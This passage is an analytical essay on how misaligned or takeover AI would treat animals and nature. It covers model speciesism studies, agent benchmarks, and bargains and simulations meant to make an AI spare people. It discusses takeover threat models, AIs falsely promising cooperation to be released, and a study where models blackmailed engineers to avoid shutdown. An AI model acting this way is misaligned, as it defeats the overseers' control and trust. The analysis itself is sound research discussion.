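Current language models provide some evidence about which kind of care AI training produces. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models for speciesism, or discrimination based on species, using 1,003 statements such as one praising a jacket made of real pigskin. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur in 49% of cases and for meat in 28%, which broadly follows Western opinion. Newer and more capable models were not consistently more critical.

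The researchers then gave seven models questions that psychologists had already put to people. On a 7-point scale of speciesist attitudes, the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, below the human average of about 3.6. They looked much less sympathetic to animals when they had to choose between animals and humans. In dilemmas where two boats were sinking and the model could save only one, the models nearly always saved one human over several dogs or pigs, even 100 of them, and did so more consistently than adults or children.

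In another set of dilemmas, the models chose whether to give medicine to a human or a chimpanzee. When the two had equal mental abilities, none of the models preferred the human, although people did. When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities, five of the seven models favored it. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models value mental ability more than species. They caution that the questions drew attention to ability, and that similar questions were probably in the models' training data.

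If they are right, these models have neither kind of care. An AI that ranked beings by ability would put itself above people, much as people put themselves above chimpanzees. It would also put people above nearly every animal, so people might still do better than wildlife.

How an AI that prefers humans would treat animals depends heavily on whether enough animals could outweigh a person. If the AI counted one person as equal to 1,000 fish, then ten trillion wild fish, the low end of Tomasik's range, would count for as much as 10 billion people, which is more than everyone alive. If no number of fish could outweigh a person, the AI would side with people over fish in every conflict. The boat dilemmas included at most 100 animals, so their results fit either view.

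*Utility Engineering (2025)* describes a way to measure such exchange rates. The researchers ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, then fit a curve to show how much it values N of something:

value = a × ln(N) + b

The constants a and b differ from one kind of life to another. For a single person the logarithm is zero, so the value is just b. The number of pigs that the model treats as equal to one person is therefore

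pigs per person = e^((b for people − b for pigs) / a for pigs)

If the difference between the two values of b were 5 and a for pigs were 1, about 150 pigs would equal one person. A logarithmic curve makes each extra animal count for less, because each doubling adds the same amount. This would partly prevent large numbers of fish from outweighing people. But the formula always gives some number, so it would not clearly identify a model that refused to trade a person for any number of pigs.

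When the researchers applied the method to nationalities, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Its developer surely did not intend that ranking, and a model could also acquire an unintended ranking of species.

Training on human text may also teach models to put humans first. In the Moral Machine experiment, people from around the world made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare, and they strongly favored humans over animals. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models (2026)* tested 75 model configurations on the same kind of dilemma and found that larger models came closer to people's preferences. This result combines preferences about species with those about other factors, including age and social status, so the trend for species alone could differ.

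### What models do when they have to act

A model's answers to questions may not predict what it will do. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. A customer asked for an exciting outing without mentioning animals, and the model searched a list of six to eight options and bought tickets. At least one option involved exploiting animals, such as a bullfight in Seville or a camel ride in Morocco. A model choosing at random would have avoided such options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them about as often, and the other nine models did so less often. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each avoided them 19% of the time.

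The researchers had made the harmful option the closest match to each customer's request, so choosing it does not mean that the models preferred to harm animals. They were apparently trying to please the customer and giving the animals little or no weight. When the researchers told them they worked for a company that favors trips good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, the share of harmless bookings rose by between 17 and 77 percentage points. The models also tended to avoid activities whose effects on animals had received more publicity. They avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time.

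*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models will use extra fuel to spare animals. Nine models each ran a pair of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 of the 208 units of fuel each tractor started with. The tractors had enough fuel to harvest the whole crop without hitting any animals. One version of the instructions told the models that their team would be scored on morality as well as on crops and teamwork, but didn't say what counted as moral. The other version didn't mention morality.

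| Model | Animals driven over when told that morality counted | Animals driven over when not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8% of the animals when told that morality counted, but its two results can't be compared because the other run had a fault. All nine models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractors, at least 99% of the time, so they understood the controls. Haiku went around a pig when told that morality counted, reasoning that it "is a living creature", but without that instruction it called the pig "just an obstacle" and drove on.

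Sparing the animals hardly affected the harvest. GPT-5.6 Terra, which killed only three animals in 712 encounters, also harvested the most of its own crop. The same model killed every animal in its way when nobody mentioned morality. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that an AI will not necessarily spare something just because sparing it takes few resources. About a fifth of the detours used no extra fuel, and some models still drove over animals in those cases.

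All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and boars fared worse than pigs in every model. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models treated farm animals partly as property. Such a preference is closer to indirect protection than to care for the animals, and it would leave most wildlife unprotected.

The text tests in *Speciesism in AI* seem to suggest the opposite. Four models mostly went along with prompts about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins. But cats and dogs are pets, and dolphins are far more popular than opossums. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's concern for an animal depends heavily on what people think of that animal.

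The tractor game put no people in the way, so it did not compare how the models treat people and animals. If the models had stopped for people without any mention of morality, that would suggest they put humans first. If they had driven over people too, the results would be better evidence of how they treat obstacles in games than of how they treat animals.

### What developers want their models to value

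Few companies publish a full account of the values they want their models to have. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* found no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. According to Lawfare, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents that set out values for use in training.

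Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to an article on Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, a test of how models reason about animals, the constitution contains an explicit instruction about not harming non-human animals. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the test, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, came last. The test's creators believe the instruction explains the change, but they object that it teaches a model to follow a rule about animals without understanding why animals matter.

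In the constitution, Anthropic also allows that Claude itself may have "some kind of consciousness or moral status" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). This makes Patel's objection more relevant to current models. If a model learned to care about all sentient beings and learned that it might be one, it could count its own copies among those it should look after.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, is mainly about people. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI says it wants models to meet the needs of users and developers, as part of its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity." The spec's central chain of command ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. OpenAI did not want models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's view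 of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model trained this way might take good care of animals if someone asked it to, but nobody would be giving it instructions after a takeover.

These documents describe what the companies are trying to build. A misaligned AI would not match them, but they may still affect which beings it ends up partly caring about. If a company trains its AI heavily to care about people and hardly mentions animals, a misaligned version is more likely to have a distorted concern for people than for animals.

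### Whether concern for animals would last

Training can make a model more considerate of animals. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models (2026)* reports that models trained to give weight to animal suffering also did so on prompts they had not seen. They did not bring it up when asked for help with programming, where it would have been irrelevant.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 invented documents that linked being a good AI with compassion for animals. Many of the documents looked like institutional reports. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animals, against 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. The comparison is uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The model also became more compassionate toward humans,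 although its new training was about animals, which gives modest support to Sutskever's idea.

The advantage disappeared after the researchers trained the model on 5,000 examples of unrelated tasks. Commercial models get far more training than that after they learn their values. Brazilek and colleagues found a similar effect in their tractor game without retraining the models. Adding four lines of driving instructions that didn't mention animals raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3% to 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%. If such small changes can override a model's concern for animals, years of training for engineering and competition could too.

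Anthropic has found mixed evidence on how far trained values carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 had done this in up to 96% of runs, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done it. In experiments on older models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misconduct to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing shutdown. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but did not help on separate audits.

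So a value can carry over from one situation to a very different one. But in a separate project on automating alignment research, Anthropic said it had not tested whether improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers use a lot of this training, which rewards results, to make models capable.

For these reasons, tests on current models are weak evidence of how a misaligned successor would treat animals. Later training could remove concern for animals from an AI that had passed every test, or instill it in one that had failed. There is better evidence for the narrower conclusion that models trained with present methods seldom act on concern for animals unless someone brings up morality or the animals. An AI that had taken over might have nobody to bring up either.

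Later models may also learn from earlier ones. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* argues that once AIs take over training better AIs, the values of each generation will reflect the character of the one before. It suggests that now may be people's last chance to influence animal welfare far into the future. A model that ignores animals unless reminded might not include that reminder in the training data it writes for its successor.

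## An AI that values nature or finds living things interesting

An AI might keep people alive for reasons that also apply to millions of other species. It might want to conserve the natural world, be curious about living things, or have a use for them. But it could act on any of these motives without caring about any individual creature, and it could satisfy most of them by keeping very few living things alive.

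### A wish to conserve nature

Some people hope that AIs will look after humanity as conservationists look after rare species. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, that the human wish to preserve nature is an odd accident and that an AI will probably have odd wishes of its own instead. Language models are trained on much writing in praise of forests, but elsewhere in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they doubt that an AI would come to want things merely because its training text mentions them. They suspect that people come to want things they read about partly because of peer pressure.

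They also point out that people care about preserving some species much more than others. Pandas have many defenders, but few people noticed when the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog, which raised its young in its stomach, died out. Many people would be glad to exterminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

Suppose an AI wanted to conserve nature, and more consistently than people do. If it cared only about preserving species, it could keep a few hundred animals of each in captivity and let the rest die. If it valued working ecosystems, it would have to keep heavy industry off most of the Earth, and wild animals would do much better.

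An AI that values nature might not spare people. Conservationists do not normally worry about a species with 8.2 billion members, and they often kill abundant animals that threaten rarer ones. New Zealand is trying to eradicate rats, stoats and possums to save its native birds. Judged by the threat they pose to rarer species, humans are the most damaging species on the planet. Perhaps 5 million people were alive before farming began, or one for every 1,600 alive now. An AI that wanted to restore the nature of that time could reduce humanity to the same number and still consider the species safe from extinction.

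Pets and livestock would have even less protection. An AI could keep wolves and let dogs die out because it sees dogs as a human product. It might see cats as a danger to birds, as the Australian officials who kill feral cats already do, and it might turn cattle pasture back into forest. Conservation differs here from most motives for sparing people, which would help a family dog before they helped a wolf.

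### Curiosity, and how few specimens it needs

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, thinks curiosity could keep people safe. In an interview recorded in August 2026 for the podcast The Builders, he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that the most important things to build into an AI are a desire for truth and curiosity. His argument about curiosity runs roughly as follows:

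1. The AI is curious.
2. A future in which people spread to several planets is more interesting than a universe without people.
3. The AI will therefore help people along, to see what becomes of them.

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares dispute premise 1. Human chess players need dedication and a will to win, but chess programs beat them without either. An AI could likewise test hypotheses and learn about the world without anything like fascination. Such an AI would study a frog only as long as the results were useful for something else.

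Musk's own comparisons count against premise 2. He told Isaacson that an AI thousands or millions of times smarter than people probably would not care about them and would leave them alone, as people leave chimpanzees in the forest. On Tablet's podcast he guessed that aliens might regard humanity as travelers on a passing boat regard an island of chimpanzees, taking one look and sailing on. He has also used apes as a warning, saying in an earlier interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the rest "into a very small habitat." People find chimpanzees fascinating and have studied them closely for decades, but the species is endangered, mostly because other people have cleared its forests or hunted it for meat.

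Premise 2 also compares having people only with not having them. An AI would choose among everything it could make from the same matter and energy, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it could build minds far more interesting than human ones. Musk may not think an interesting universe has to contain people. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Musk would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

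A curious AI might learn more from a hectare of rainforest than from another city. If it was trained on human writing, it already knows a lot about humans, but biologists have not described most species of insect. Since it could not recover what it had destroyed, it would have reason to study the forest before building on it. At Ord's rate, it would lose only one part in 5 billion of cosmic resources for each year of study.

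Still, the AI would not have to keep the forest afterward. Suppose there are 10 million species of animals, plants and fungi, with an average genome of a billion letters. At two bits per letter, one genome from every species would fill about 2,500 terabytes, roughly a millionth of the space needed for the images of a single human brain. If the AI also froze a thousand one-milliliter tissue samples of each species, they would fill about four Olympic swimming pools.

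A genome leaves out whatever animals learn from one another. Many young songbirds copy their songs from adults, and young cranes learn migration routes by following older ones. An AI could record the songs and the routes, but to watch the animals learn it would need live ones. It would not need many. Geneticists estimate how much of a population's genetic diversity a small group of founders carries with a simple formula:

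share of diversity kept = 1 − 1/(2N)

N is the number of unrelated animals that start the new population. Twenty founders carry 97.5% of the genetic diversity on average, although they miss many rare variants. Their descendants lose more diversity unless the group grows quickly. Twenty animals from each of the roughly 75,000 known vertebrate species would total 1.5 million, about 14 times as many animals as British and Irish zoos and aquariums hold. Trillions of other vertebrates, nearly all of them fish, could die without the AI losing much knowledge.

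Twenty people would carry 97.5% of human genetic diversity. They would carry much less of human culture, but most of that is already in libraries and on computers. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values people as historical relics and preserves their brains in amber, or just keeps a file recording how their atoms were arranged. It might occasionally run emulations of them. Pets would add little to such a collection, because only an owner would see much difference between their Labrador and another.

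Some kinds of curiosity would require more space. An AI that wanted to see how evolution proceeds over the next million years would need large populations and whole landscapes, because new species seldom arise in captivity. It would also have a reason not to interfere, which would spare the ecosystem but would not save a frog from being eaten by a heron. An AI that preferred experiments might remove every predator from a continent to study the effects.

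Being interesting to an AI can be dangerous in other ways. When Musk made an early version of his claim, Fortune (2023) compared it to a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures forever as its only entertainment. Curious people have treated animals badly without malice. Naturalists have pinned millions of beetles to boards, and researchers had to slice up the fruit fly's nervous system to map it.

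### Why an AI might edit what it keeps

Even an AI that kept living populations might change them, as humans might. The larvae of jewel wasps, screwworm flies and botflies chew through the flesh of living animals, which must often be agonizing. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that most people, given unlimited technology, would preserve these insects exactly as they are. People might engineer the larvae to release an anesthetic, or make the adults lay their eggs in plants. They would still want to conserve nature, but they would alter what they conserved because they also want animals not to suffer.

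An AI's wish to preserve would be mixed up with its other wishes in the same way, and those could be very strange. The AI might find some human states of mind abhorrent, as people find the screwworm's habits. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might breed humans who had no music, or who never felt lonely. They offer these as examples, not predictions, to show that a wish to preserve does not protect whatever the AI's other preferences count against.

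People's treatment of the screwworm fits this only in part. Starting in the 1950s, the United States drove the fly out of the country by releasing huge numbers of sterilized males, mainly to protect cattle. Nobody tried to make it gentler. That may only reflect the technology of the time, but many conservationists would object to a gentler screwworm even if someone could make one, because they value wild animals for being wild. An AI could prefer to leave things unaltered, just as it could dislike loneliness. A curious AI would also have reason to leave animals unaltered, since an altered animal is poor evidence of how the original lived, and a careful scientist keeps an untouched group for comparison.

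Dogs are the clearest example of how a more powerful species can change another. Over thousands of years, people bred wolves into animals that suited human work and taste. Dogs have mostly had food and company, and they far outnumber wolves. But some have faces so flat that they struggle to breathe, because people liked the look. An AI could change dogs again, or breed people to suit its own work and taste.

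Wild animals might escape the worst of this. An AI that learned from human text would probably acquire more preferences about human minds and behavior than about beetles, so it would find more to correct in people. It might leave beetles unchanged because it had no preferences about them, but for the same reason it might not bother to keep them. Changing one part of an ecosystem can also require other changes. Many parasitic wasps kill caterpillars. If an AI made these wasps lay their eggs in plants instead, the caterpillars would multiply, the plants would have a new pest, and the AI would have to intervene again or let the forest decline.

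An AI could edit humans and other animals without killing any of them. If it left every living sparrow and person alone and altered only their offspring, no unedited person would remain within a century or so, and a count of survivors might not reveal the change at all.

### Whether machines would need living things

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable, a system he called Gaia, argued in *Novacene* (2019) that intelligent machines would protect living things out of self-interest. Nautilus published an adapted extract, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020). Lovelock used "cyborgs" to mean machines that would design and build themselves. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, but he writes, in a passage quoted in Mustoe's *Book review of Novacene*, that life on land and in the oceans has kept the Earth from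 overheating like Venus by drawing carbon dioxide out of the air. Machines on Earth would need a cool planet too, so he concluded that they would need people "and the whole organic world" to keep it that way.

The Sun brightens by only about 1% every 100 million years. In Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, Lovelock acknowledged that cyborgs might not worry about the final overheating, because they would think at least 10,000 times faster than people and it would seem unbelievably distant. At that speed, a century would feel like a million years. In The MIT Press Reader's *Gaia’s Fever*, an extract from the book, he gives a more urgent reason for concern, which is that an asteroid or a volcano could kill so much life that the survivors could not cool the planet again. This risk makes a cool Earth more valuable now, but it also makes living things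 look like an unreliable way to keep it cool.

The machines' own industry would be a much bigger source of heat. Industry using 60 times as much energy as people do now would add as much heat as 100 million years of solar brightening. Living things could not offset much more than that. Each halving of the carbon dioxide in the air lets the Earth shed extra heat equal to about 1.5% of the sunlight it absorbs. Carbon dioxide could fall by about one and a half halvings from today's level before many plants began to starve for lack of it, which would offset heat equal to a little over 2% of absorbed sunlight. One or two more doublings of industry's energy use would cancel that, and natural processes would need many thousands of years to draw down the gas.

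Lovelock saw life as only one of the machines' options for cooling the Earth. He suggested that they might cover large areas of it with mirrors, according to Euronews (2019), and The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* notes that he expected other kinds of engineering to help as well. An AI with factories in space could also shade the Earth or move its computers elsewhere.

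If an AI did rely on life for cooling, it would want the organisms that remove the most carbon, such as trees, plankton and microbes. This would also spare some animals, because trees grow in soil full of mites and worms, and many need animals to carry their pollen or seeds. But the AI could do without tigers, dogs and almost all people, and it might prefer that nothing ate the plankton.

Lovelock expected the protection to be temporary. He wrote that the machines would need organic life "initially at least," and hoped for a peaceful retirement for people and the rest of Gaia. Some people might end up on display, as plants are at Kew Gardens in London. Later the machines might replace plants with electronic equivalents, including trees that grew batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen would then fall to levels lethal to people. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," he wrote. So even if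 his argument is right, it gives the machines a reason to protect animals only until they find a better way to cool the planet.

Musk has proposed a different use that applies only to people. On Tablet's podcast he said that humans could serve as a backup, because they have proved themselves on Earth and nobody has yet shown digital superintelligence to be reliable. People in a shelter whose machines made their air would be a poor backup, because they would die when the machines failed. A good backup population would need soil, crops and a livable climate that worked without the AI. Keeping these could protect a good deal of nature, at least where those people lived. The AI could instead keep spare copies of its software in a vault, which would take up less land than people and be less likely to build a rival.

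### Whether nature could survive without people

If an AI could value nature without valuing people, animals might outlive humanity. But plex, a pseudonymous writer on AI risk, is confident that an AI that wiped out humanity would wipe out nature too. Many people take comfort in the thought that forests would slowly cover the cities after a nuclear war. Plex argues that an AI catastrophe would be different because the AI would still be there, competing with plants and animals for sunlight and materials. It would compete far more effectively than people, who already influence nearly 90% of plant growth on land. An AI with self-replicating factories might take the whole planet apart, since there are millions of tons of rock and metal under each square meter of the Earth's surface.

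One reader doubted that an AI could use most of the planet, which is largely iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium. Scarcer elements might run out first. But an AI could ruin the surface with heat long before it dug very deep. The same reader noted that when oxygen first built up in the air and poisoned much of the life at the time, some microbes survived in places without oxygen. Microbes in deep rock might also survive an AI's industry, so life could continue without animals.

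Another reader objected to plex's confidence, arguing that even a misaligned AI probably would not kill everyone, and that survivors with even a tiny share of the resources could easily preserve some nature. In reply, plex said that this was a separate question, because the argument was only about what happens to nature if everyone dies. An AI that has killed everyone probably saw no reason to hold back, so nature probably does have better prospects with an AI that has shown some restraint by keeping even a few people.

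The chance that nature survives if people do is different from the chance that people survive if nature does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that after an AI takeover nature survives in 1% of the cases where everyone dies and in 30% of the cases where some people live. Using Greenblatt's 25% chance of human extinction after a takeover, people would survive in about 99% of the cases where nature does.

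| After an AI takeover | Nature survives | Nature is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Some people survive | 22.5% | 52.5% |
| Everyone dies | 0.25% | 24.75% |

In this example, some people are alive in about 99% of the cases where nature survives, but nature survives in only 30% of the cases where people are alive. Someone could therefore infer human survival from the survival of whales much more confidently than the reverse.

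How small the 0.25% should be depends on why the AI killed everyone. Soares pointed out that people, unlike animals, could build a rival AI. One reader raised a possible exception to plex's argument, in which an early system is only as clever as the best human scientists, though much faster. People might discover that it was misaligned and shut it down, so it might kill them before it had any use for the land, and leave the elk alone.

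Greenblatt attributes about 5 of his 25 percentage points to killing during the takeover. If nature outlived people only in those cases, the assumed 1% would mean that it survived in 1 in 20 of them, and an assumed 0.1% would mean 1 in 200. To be as confident as plex, someone would have to be nearly certain that an AI that killed people out of fear would go on to build on a vast scale. Most of these writers do expect that. If they are right, the elk would outlive people only until the factories reached them.

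Two other exceptions don't depend on the AI stopping. The AI might value nature for its own sake but not value people, which plex treats as an edge case and one reader thought would require a peculiar near miss. Or someone might deliberately use an AI to kill everyone. If they did so because they thought humanity was destroying the living world, they might also instruct the AI to protect the forests.

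## An AI that spares people as part of a bargain

An AI with no concern for people or nature might still keep people alive if someone else made it worthwhile. It would then provide what that party valued, using as few resources as the party would accept, so whether animals survived would depend on what the party insisted on.

In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt lists aliens and distant civilizations among those who might reward an AI for sparing people. The same reasoning would apply to whales and forests if any of these parties valued them, since an indifferent AI would have no preference about which it spared.

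### Two contracts

Suppose one buyer pays an AI to preserve every human mind, and another pays it to leave the Earth as it is.

| | Preserve human minds | Leave the Earth as it is |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Scans everyone, then runs or stores the copies | Keeps heavy industry off the planet and limits heat |
| Wild animals | Die when industry destroys their habitat | Live much as they do now |
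| Livestock | Die, because uploads need no meat | Stay on farms for as long as people keep farming |
| Pets | Survive only if the buyer cares whether their owners are content | Stay with their owners |

The contract for minds would kill the animals now on farms, but it would also end animal farming. Someone who cared mostly about farmed animals might therefore prefer it, even though it would destroy nature.

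Even if the buyer insisted that people keep their bodies, the AI wouldn't have to leave them the Earth. One commenter proposed a space station with an apartment for everyone. It would take about 120 cubic meters of material per person, or about 1,000 cubic kilometers in total, which is a billionth of the planet. The proposal includes no material for housing animals such as elephants.

### Deals with people before a takeover

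The AI could bargain most directly with the people who build it. They could offer a misaligned AI money, computing power or legal rights if it admitted its aims and did not seize control. If both sides kept the deal, the AI would not take over, and people would continue to decide what happens to animals. A deal meant to hold after a takeover would be harder to make, because people could no longer enforce it.

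In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares imagines someone deciding whether to release an AI that promises them half the universe. They think there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word, which gives them a quarter of the universe on average, so they release it. But an AI that plans to break the promise looks the same to them, so they would release that one too, and it would get the whole universe instead of half.

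Keeping the promise benefits the AI only if people can tell which AIs are honest and release only those. Soares compares people who lack this ability to a rock with "cooperate" written on it. An AI gains by betraying the rock, because the rock does the same thing either way. He adds that anyone who understood an AI well enough to check its promises could probably build one with good aims instead.

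A temporary deal is easier to imagine than a permanent one. Greenblatt notes that an AI might avoid killing people to keep human allies for a transitional period. It would have to feed those allies, so it would have a reason to keep farms running. Wild animals would benefit only if the allies insisted on protecting them, and the AI would lose its reason to listen once robots could do the allies' work.

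### Selling stored people to aliens

Soares's essay also describes how an AI might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later meets aliens who would trade something for the scans. Kind aliens might then run the scans and give people a small place to live. Soares does not regard this as people trading with the AI, because they would have lost everything and would be relying on the compassion of strangers.

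The AI would probably have to wait a long time to meet aliens it could trade with. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since closer ones would already have taken the Earth. If they and the AI spread toward each other at nearly the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years.

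A living forest would not stay the same for that long. Fifty million years ago, the ancestors of whales still had legs. An AI that wanted to offer today's species would do better to store their genomes, which would take up very little room compared with the brain scans. It would keep a living wilderness only if it expected buyers to insist on one.

A 2025 reply to Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes argued that aliens buying humans from an AI could want very different things. Some might pay extra for a humanity that had lived freely with a whole star system to itself, while others might prefer a pristine copy in stasis to a population that had changed for millions of years in poor conditions. The writer therefore thought even 10% was too high an estimate of the chance that people would simply get to live on for the sake of trade.

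### Payment from worlds where people kept control

Acausal trade is a bargain between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits into branches, and in some of them people may keep control of their AIs. Those people could decide, for example, to make paperclips for a paperclip-loving AI that took over in another branch, but only if they predicted that it would spare the people there. The AI could predict their decision in turn. If it wanted as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere, even where it would never see them, it would have a reason to spare the people in its branch.

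Survivors with powerful AIs of their own might predict well enough to avoid being like the rock. But they would have to pay more if few branches succeeded. For an AI that values resources equally in every branch, the bargain is worthwhile if

payment where people win > AI's loss where people lose × (chance of losing ÷ chance of winning)

If people keep control in one branch out of eleven, the survivors must give the AI more than ten planets for each planet it gives up. Matolcsi thinks they could easily set aside a ten-millionth of their resources for such trades. That would be enough to have people uploaded, which would take a trillionth of the AI's resources, if people kept control in more than about one branch in 100,000. It would be enough to compensate the AI for a month's delay, which might save the Earth, only if people kept control in more than about one branch in 6,000. If the odds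 were between those two, the survivors could save people but not nature.

Soares suspects that the odds are far worse. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success need not think it succeeds in 20% of branches, because the outcome may already be nearly settled and the 20% may only reflect not knowing which way it will go. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, humanity would succeed in about one branch in 38 billion trillion. Soares calculates that the survivors in those branches could spend everything they had and still struggle to buy even one star for the people in the branches where humanity lost.

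Matolcsi doubts that the chance is so low. He also thinks the AI should consider not just the branches that start from today but all civilizations roughly like ours, including those that diverged from our history 200 years ago. Another participant compared the bargain to insurance, which everyone would want to buy before learning how competent they were. A critic replied that people do not share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker. A careless civilization might still get cover by giving more in return, but it could then probably get less of it, and keeping people as uploads is the form of cover that takes the fewest resources.

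### Simulations that reward restraint

Matolcsi presents much the same bargain in terms of simulations:

1. A civilization that keeps control of its AIs spreads through space and grows rich.
2. It simulates many worlds that are about to build powerful AI, convincingly enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
3. If a simulated AI takes over but binds itself never to harm people, and does so before investigating whether its world is real, the civilization gives it ten real planets.
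4. An AI that takes over in our world cannot rule out that it is in such a simulation, so it spares people in case it is.

Simulation removes one difficulty with acausal trade. Soares had objected that survivors would not know whether the AI that killed their counterparts wanted paperclips or gold obelisks, but they could find out by watching the AI in a simulation.

Soares had also criticized weaker versions of the plan. In one, the AI gives people half the universe, and they use some of it to reward simulated copies of the AI with 1%. The AI would end up with 51% when it could have kept everything. In another, people threaten to punish the copies, but Soares expects a capable AI to ignore threats to avoid encouraging more. Matolcsi agrees with both criticisms. In his version, the civilization would reward the AI using resources that the civilization had won for itself, and an AI that refused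 the offer could still live on a server.

The rewards he suggests are all for people. He would give the AI ten planets if it left people free on Earth for at least a billion years, with a deduction for each person it killed during the takeover. He would give it two if it killed everyone physically but ran them as uploads with real experiences. He would give another ten for improvements to the Earth that he and its inhabitants accepted. The only protection for animals is that people living freely on Earth might object to losing them.

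Even the larger offer for sparing the Earth may not be enough. Matolcsi made up the number ten, and real offers would have to be much larger to make up for any delay. Suppose the survivors kept his ratio and offered 10 trillionths of cosmic resources for people on Earth and 2 trillionths for uploads, and the AI thought it was as likely to be in a simulation as not. Uploading everyone would use one trillionth, so the AI would come out ahead. Sparing the Earth would mean a month's delay, which would lose the AI about 17 trillionths, so it would expect a net loss. The AI would therefore upload everyone and use the planet. The survivors would have to double both offers before it preferred to spare the Earth.

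The AI must also believe that whoever is judging it would reward it for sparing people. Soares asks why a simulator wouldn't reward it for filling the universe with corkscrews instead. *Our Reality* proposes that our world is probably a simulation run by a misaligned AI to learn what rivals it may meet in space. That simulator would have no obvious reason to reward an AI for sparing anyone. Matolcsi answers that a civilization descended from people has at least as good a reason to simulate the Earth, so the AI should take seriously the possibility that such a civilization is running the simulation. One commenter estimated about a 2% chance that, because of possible simulators and aliens, keeping people would matter to an AI's own survival. Even that chance could be enough for the AI to keep people as uploads, which take few resources.

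The tests could harm animals too. If computer simulations were not convincing enough, Matolcsi would set aside physical planets where life would evolve until it built AI, which would presumably involve wild animals eating one another for ages. He would prefer the simulated people and animals to feel nothing or to be played by willing actors. Failing that, he wants every being to end up glad that it existed, but the afterlife he proposes to compensate for suffering is for the humans.

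### Who would pay for animals

Matolcsi favors the trade because he does not want his friends and their children to die. He admits that it is a bad trade for someone who wants as much happiness as possible, because the survivors give up several planets to save one. People who share his motive would want humans to live on a familiar Earth, which would benefit wildlife.

Buyers who care about more kinds of minds might do less for Earth's animals. In If Anyone Builds It's *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about "the welfare of minds in general," even minds quite unlike ours. They are discussing AIs and aliens, but the phrase would also cover a pig if pigs have minds. Soares doubts, however, that survivors should spend their resources on lost branches. They might do more good by buying the stored minds of dead aliens met at the edge of their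 territory. Similarly, someone who just wanted more happy pigs could raise them at home. Only buyers who care about the particular animals, species or planet the AI controls need to deal with it.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes likewise objected that alien buyers would have to be sad that humans were gone in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for. It is hard to see why aliens would feel this about tigers, but they would also lack our bias toward humans and might find an octopus just as interesting as a human. Greenblatt replies to such doubts that a tiny fraction of civilizations could be enough if they spent a meaningful share of their resources.

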